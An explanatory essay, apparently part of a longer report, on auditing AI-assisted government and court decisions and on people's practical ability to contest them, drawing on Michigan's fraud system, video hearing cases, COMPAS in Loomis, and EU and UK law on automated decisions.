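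A system can have a high accuracy rate and still have serious problems. If fewer than 5% of people commit fraud, a system that never accuses anyone will be right more than 95% of the time. If a system gives probabilities, the agency should also check their calibration, which means whether events happen as often as predicted. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the predicted outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of court risk scores report calibration.

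Outcome figures can show that decisions have changed, but not whether the old or new decisions were right. To find out, the agency needs blind re-decision, in which it picks AI-assisted cases at random each month and a second official decides them from the original documents, without seeing the AI's draft or the first decision. Officials sometimes disagree even without AI, so the agency should also re-decide cases from its AI-free group for comparison. If second officials disagree with 12% of AI-assisted decisions and 5% of the others, the system has probably added errors.

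This check can require only a few cases when errors are common. A random sample of 20 of Michigan's computer-only fraud findings would have contained about 17 that the agency later reversed. Rare errors require a larger sample. If reviewers find no serious mistake in 300 random cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%.

Some of the reviewers should come from outside the agency and work from the law instead of the agency's manual. Averaging was official policy in both Michigan and Australia, so a reviewer who followed the manual would have confirmed the wrong result.

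The system should also log its advice, the official's decision and whether the official opened the original documents. Together with the blind reviews, these logs help to show whether a low override rate reflects good advice or careless checking. Disagreeing with the machine should be no harder than agreeing with it. A consultant for Michigan's agency recommended that an examiner check each of the computer's decisions, which would have been safer than what the agency did, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

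Finally, the agency should decide before the launch what results would make it stop using the system. It might pause the system if blind reviewers find serious errors in more than 5% of cases, or if judges overturn the agency's decisions on appeal much more often than before. The agency needs a baseline for appeals because reversals can be common even without a faulty system. In the year to September 2016, after the automatic fraud findings had stopped, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them.

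Frequent checks also create false alarms. If an agency tests for a change every month at the 5% level, a system that hasn't changed has a 46% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter monthly level of about 0.4% keeps the yearly chance near 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. As a compromise, the agency could order extra blind reviews after a weak signal and stop the system only after a strong one.

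Someone whose budget does not depend on the system should decide whether to stop it, and stopping it should also suspend the effects of decisions already made. In Michigan, the automatic findings ended in August 2015, but the agency was still taking money from one woman's wages and tax refunds in July 2016, three months before it reconsidered her case.

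## Can people contest the outcome?

When an agency stops using a faulty system, the people it has already wronged still need the decisions in their cases changed. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge them and have the decision changed. The ability must be practical because people can have a right of appeal that hardly any of them use.

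### From a wrong decision to a remedy

A claimant whom an agency has wrongly refused with the help of AI has to get through five steps:

1. She finds out that a system played a part in the decision.
2. She sees the record and the reasons, including what the system produced.
3. She has enough time and help to answer them.
4. She reaches a reviewer who has the power to change the result.
5. She gets a remedy that repairs the harm, such as back payments.

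Many people will fail at the first step. English judges, for example, don't generally have to tell the parties that they used AI.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 10% of the people affected appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed. The appeals correct 60 decisions (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60) and leave 940 uncorrected. If people disengage, as detained immigrants seem to do over video, and only half as many appeal, the appeals correct 30. The success rate is still 60%, so an agency that tracked only that rate would not notice that fewer wrong decisions were being corrected.

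Several obstacles can combine to make the appeal rate this low, even if none is large on its own. If half of the 1,000 people realise there is something to challenge, half of those get the record before the deadline, and 40% of those find the time and help they need, 100 people appeal.

Increasing the number of appeals would help more than improving appeal hearings. If 60 of 100 appeals succeed, raising the success rate to 90% would bring the number of corrected decisions to 90. Doubling the number of appeals would bring it to 120, if the extra appeals are as strong as the others. Most appeals of Michigan's automatic fraud findings succeeded, but appeals settled only a small share of the cases.

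### Proving that video made a difference

A person who gets a review may still have to prove that the technology affected the result. In 1997, three people in New Hampshire who could not afford the bail set at their video hearings argued that the hearings violated due process. The judge was in a courtroom, while defendants appeared from the Nashua police station, where a lawyer could sit beside them.

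In *Larose & a. v. Superintendent, Hillsborough County Correction Admin* (1997), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire weighed the defendants' interest in reasonable bail, the risk that video would lead to wrong decisions, and the government's interest in saving money and avoiding violence. The court rejected the challenge because it saw no evidence that video increased the risk of wrong decisions, and nobody had shown that judges set higher bail by video.

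The defendants' expert, a clinical psychologist, thought that video would bias judges against them, but he had never watched a recording of a video bail hearing or spoken to a judge or defendant who had taken part in one. He also could not explain why some defendants on video had received bail they could afford. This was a poor reason to doubt him, because video can raise average bail by half and still leave some people with amounts they can pay.

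The evidence the court wanted did not exist. Diamond and colleagues published such evidence for Chicago 13 years later. The New Hampshire case was the only ruling they could find on whether video bail hearings are constitutional. A single defendant could not have produced the evidence, because nobody can tell from one bail amount what the judge would have set in person. The state ran the hearings and could have tested them much more easily. The court may still have been right about Nashua, since having a lawyer beside the defendant removes one of the main problems in Chicago.

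Colcer Rapheal, an asylum seeker from Liberia, had more success with a narrower argument. At her video hearing in 2006, she said that rebels had killed her family because her father, Michael Rapheal, worked for the country's former president. But a handwritten note in an immigration officer's report of an earlier interview gave her maiden name as "Kocoker". She testified that she had never heard that name. The immigration judge disbelieved her because of the note and ordered her deported.

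In *Rapheal v. Mukasey* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected Rapheal's general challenge to video hearings. It also found that video had not deprived her of her lawyer's help, partly because neither she nor her lawyer had asked to talk in private during the hearing. But immigration law entitles people to a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence against them. Nothing in the transcript showed that Rapheal had been able to see a report used against her from her end of the video link, and there was no recording to check. The court therefore ordered a new hearing.

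Rapheal only had to show that seeing the note and responding to it could have changed the judge's view of her credibility, and with it the outcome. She did not have to prove that she would otherwise have won. The court was concerned that she may not have seen the note, although Eagly summarises the case as if it were about the effect of video itself on credibility.

Missing evidence hurt the defendants in New Hampshire, while a gap in the record helped Rapheal, partly because they made different claims. Arguing that video or AI tends to produce harsher decisions requires statistics, but someone who argues that she never saw the AI summary in her file can rely on the file alone. She still has to know that the summary exists, and she may have to object during the hearing, as Rapheal's lawyer should have done if lawyer and client needed to talk privately.

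A court or legislature can also remove the need to prove in each case that the technology influenced the decision. Bradley and Farber (2022) propose barring immigration judges from disbelieving people because of their demeanour in a video hearing. A similar rule could bar officials from disbelieving a claimant because of a contradiction that appears only in an AI summary. The Iranian man whose "late March" became "early January" would then not have to show that the summary had influenced anyone.

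### A secret risk score

Eric Loomis wanted to challenge risk scores whose formula a company kept secret. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation.

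In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, treated the way it weighted each factor as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. It said he could correct any of the 21 listed answers about his history, such as how often the police had arrested him, and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

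The right to correct the answers would help the man whose record contains someone else's conviction. But he also needs to show how much the error raised his score. The points in the Public Safety Assessment are public, so his lawyer can calculate this exactly. If the formula were secret, she could only say that his score should probably be lower, and she could not challenge the formula itself. Loomis's expert testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

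The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings. When the court ruled, these included that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

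A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful but can't tell from them which scores are wrong. Requiring independent reasons for a sentence can also make it harder to challenge. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court let it stand, but a judge can be sincerely mistaken about whether the scores had an influence.

### Suing the judge

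In Nevada, T. Matthew Phillips tried to sue Mari Parlade, the judge who had ruled in his family law case, for allegedly relying wholly on AI. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, even malicious ones, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act.

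Berman (2026), *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, describes a federal court's dismissal of the case on 12 August 2026. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal function of a judge, took place in chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets this test however the judge produced the ruling.

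Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. The court did not decide whether a judge may delegate a ruling to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Immunity prevents people from suing the judge for damages, but they can still appeal the ruling.

Judges have immunity for good reason, since every case has a loser and judges who feared a lawsuit from each one might decide timidly. Phillips himself may have to show why he is not a "vexatious litigant" (someone who abuses the right to sue), according to Yona in *No Can Sue*. But a lawsuit can force people to disclose evidence, and this one ended without anyone establishing how Parlade had written her ruling. An appeal normally relies on the ruling and the case record, which may not show whether AI wrote the draft. A rule requiring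 judges to disclose their use of AI would therefore help litigants more than a right to sue judges.

### Automated decisions in European and UK law

Some European rights apply without proof that a system caused harm. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, as German law does for automatic tax assessments. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for criminal justice authorities.

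The GDPR's right to an explanation would apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out most of the AI that courts use. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) note in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the right would cover only "robot judges", while developers mostly build systems that support human judges.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rule because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank because it did not calculate the score.

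If courts applied the same reasoning to an official who signs AI drafts, they would need to know how strongly the official relied on the drafts. How often the official agrees with the drafts is a poor measure of that reliance. In Dane County, the judge's decisions usually matched the risk score's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. To measure reliance, an agency would need to compare these decisions with some cases decided without AI.

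In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such independent check on Northpointe's claim to secrecy. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the Court said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to enable people to contest the decision.

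The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only advise. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, as well as some systems for deciding on benefits and asylum. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. However, a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. Developers of summarising tools may claim this exemption, even though an error in a summary can change the outcome of a case.

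Most of the duties for these systems do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the date for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the delay includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until a court settles this, an agency has an argument for refusing requests for an explanation.

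In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in many more situations, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about religion, health or ethnicity. Asylum claims often involve such data. Organisations must give people information about an automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

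| Law | Does it cover AI that only advises? | What can the person ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if the decision draws strongly on the AI's output | An explanation and, in many cases, human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not if a person is meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

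The UK safeguards apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. Approving every draft in ten seconds should not count as meaningful involvement, but a claimant would need the agency's records to show that an official did this.

### Which explanations help?

Even when people have a right to an explanation, the explanation may not help them contest the outcome. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether explanations should describe the system in general or the specific result, and whether they must be faithful, meaning true to how the system produced its output.

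General explanations cover things like how developers tested a system and how often it is wrong. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but explains its predictions only in general terms. A litigant could use such an explanation to argue that the court should not rely on ADELE at all, but not to find what went wrong in her own case. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether cases are well founded in law, gives specific reasons for each result. These are more useful if they are true, but false reasons might lead a litigant to spend her whole appeal attacking a factor that did not affect the result.

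Engineers can also test a system without looking inside it. One method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This shows which details mattered for that case and very similar ones. But different methods can produce plausible explanations that contradict each other, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

Another option is to use a system simple enough to read directly, such as a risk score with a published point system. Simpler systems are sometimes less accurate, but Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones. A court should therefore ask for evidence that a secret formula predicts better before accepting the secrecy. Courts have no such alternative for drafting rulings, because every language model is a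 large neural network.

An explanation that misstates the reasons for a decision is almost useless for correcting errors. It also fails on what Metikoš and van Domselaar call the dignitarian view, which holds that people should be able to answer the case against them whether or not it changes the result, because they would be arguing against reasons that nobody used. The two views differ more over cost. If only accuracy counts, an expensive explanation may not be worth providing in a small traffic case, while someone who sees an explanation as a right would not let the price decide. Metikoš and van Domselaar themselves favour a relational approach, which treats litigants as social beings and looks at whether explanations work for them in practice.

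The most practical way to explain a language model's recommendation may be to run the model again. Suppose the Iranian man asks the agency to run its system 100 times on his file as it stands and 100 times with the date corrected. If the system recommends refusal in 70 of the runs with the wrong date, "early January", and in 25 of the runs with the right one, the error clearly mattered to its recommendation. He would not need to know how the model works. The agency would need to have kept the right records, and the result would not show how the recommendation influenced the official. Still, it would be much better evidence than the defendants in New Hampshire could have obtained.

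### Asking for a person instead

People who distrust a procedure may prefer to avoid it. In October 2026, the UK's Ministry of Justice announced a pilot in which judges can remotely hear cases from courts hundreds of miles away. According to Carolino (2026), *UK justice ministry rolls out technology for remote hearings pilot*, participants keep the right to request a face-to-face hearing.

A right to request an in-person hearing is of little use if courts usually refuse. Rapheal asked for one and did not get it, even though the government had to take her further to the video link than to the courtroom. New Hampshire's bail law, as published by Justia, lets a defendant ask for witnesses to testify in court at a later bail hearing, but the witnesses may testify by video unless the judge finds their presence necessary. American immigration judges rarely moved detained cases from video to an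 in-person hearing. The Ministry of Justice should therefore publish how many people in its pilot ask for an in-person hearing and how many get one.

To give people an equivalent right to a human decision, the agency would have to tell them, before the decision, what the AI does and what the human alternative involves, not just give them a box to tick. People without a lawyer may not know which option is better for them, so they would also need access to independent advice.

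The human route would have to be about as fast as the AI one. If the AI decides in two days and an official takes six months, a claimant who cannot pay her rent has no real choice. People in detention face the same pressure when applying to stay in the country keeps them locked up longer. Some delay may be unavoidable, but the agency could start or continue payments while people wait.

The official would also have to make a new decision from the original documents rather than the AI's draft, and be free to reach a different result. Nobody should treat the request as a sign that the person has something to hide.

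### Is a human decision better?

Human officials and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so an official may notice an error that a second AI would repeat. An official can also see that a rule produces a cruel result in a case its drafters did not foresee. And some people want another human to consider what they say, even if the outcome stays the same. British judges have recognised that prisoners seeking release have a similar interest.

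In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers arguments based on accuracy, participation, reason-giving and wider harm to society, and finds none strong enough to justify a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system for errors, discrimination or misuse of their data. On this view, replacing a good system with a worse human decision-maker does not help the person. The evidence on risk scores gives this some support, since human overrides can introduce bias that the score did not have.

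But the right Huq proposes would face the same difficulty as the New Hampshire challenge. A person can't tell from her own refusal whether a system is well calibrated. She would need error rates from thousands of cases, and the agency or its supplier holds that data. Huq's proposal could work if agencies had to publish independent tests, or if advocacy groups and regulators could bring the challenge on behalf of everyone affected.

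Having human officials review an AI's decisions could reduce wrongful refusals even if the AI makes fewer of them than officials working alone. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and refuses 300 of them, 40 wrongly, while officials deciding all 1,000 alone would wrongly refuse 80. Replacing the AI with officials would double the number of wrongful refusals, as Huq would expect. But if officials reviewed the AI's 300 refusals and corrected 60% of the errors, 16 wrongful refusals would remain. The officials might also overturn some correct refusals, and the benefit would shrink if they missed the same things as the AI.

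This review would require 300 human decisions instead of 1,000. Officials would correct 24 of the 40 errors if they reviewed every refusal, but only two or three if people had to request a review and only 10% of those wrongly refused did so. The agency should therefore send every refusal to a person automatically.
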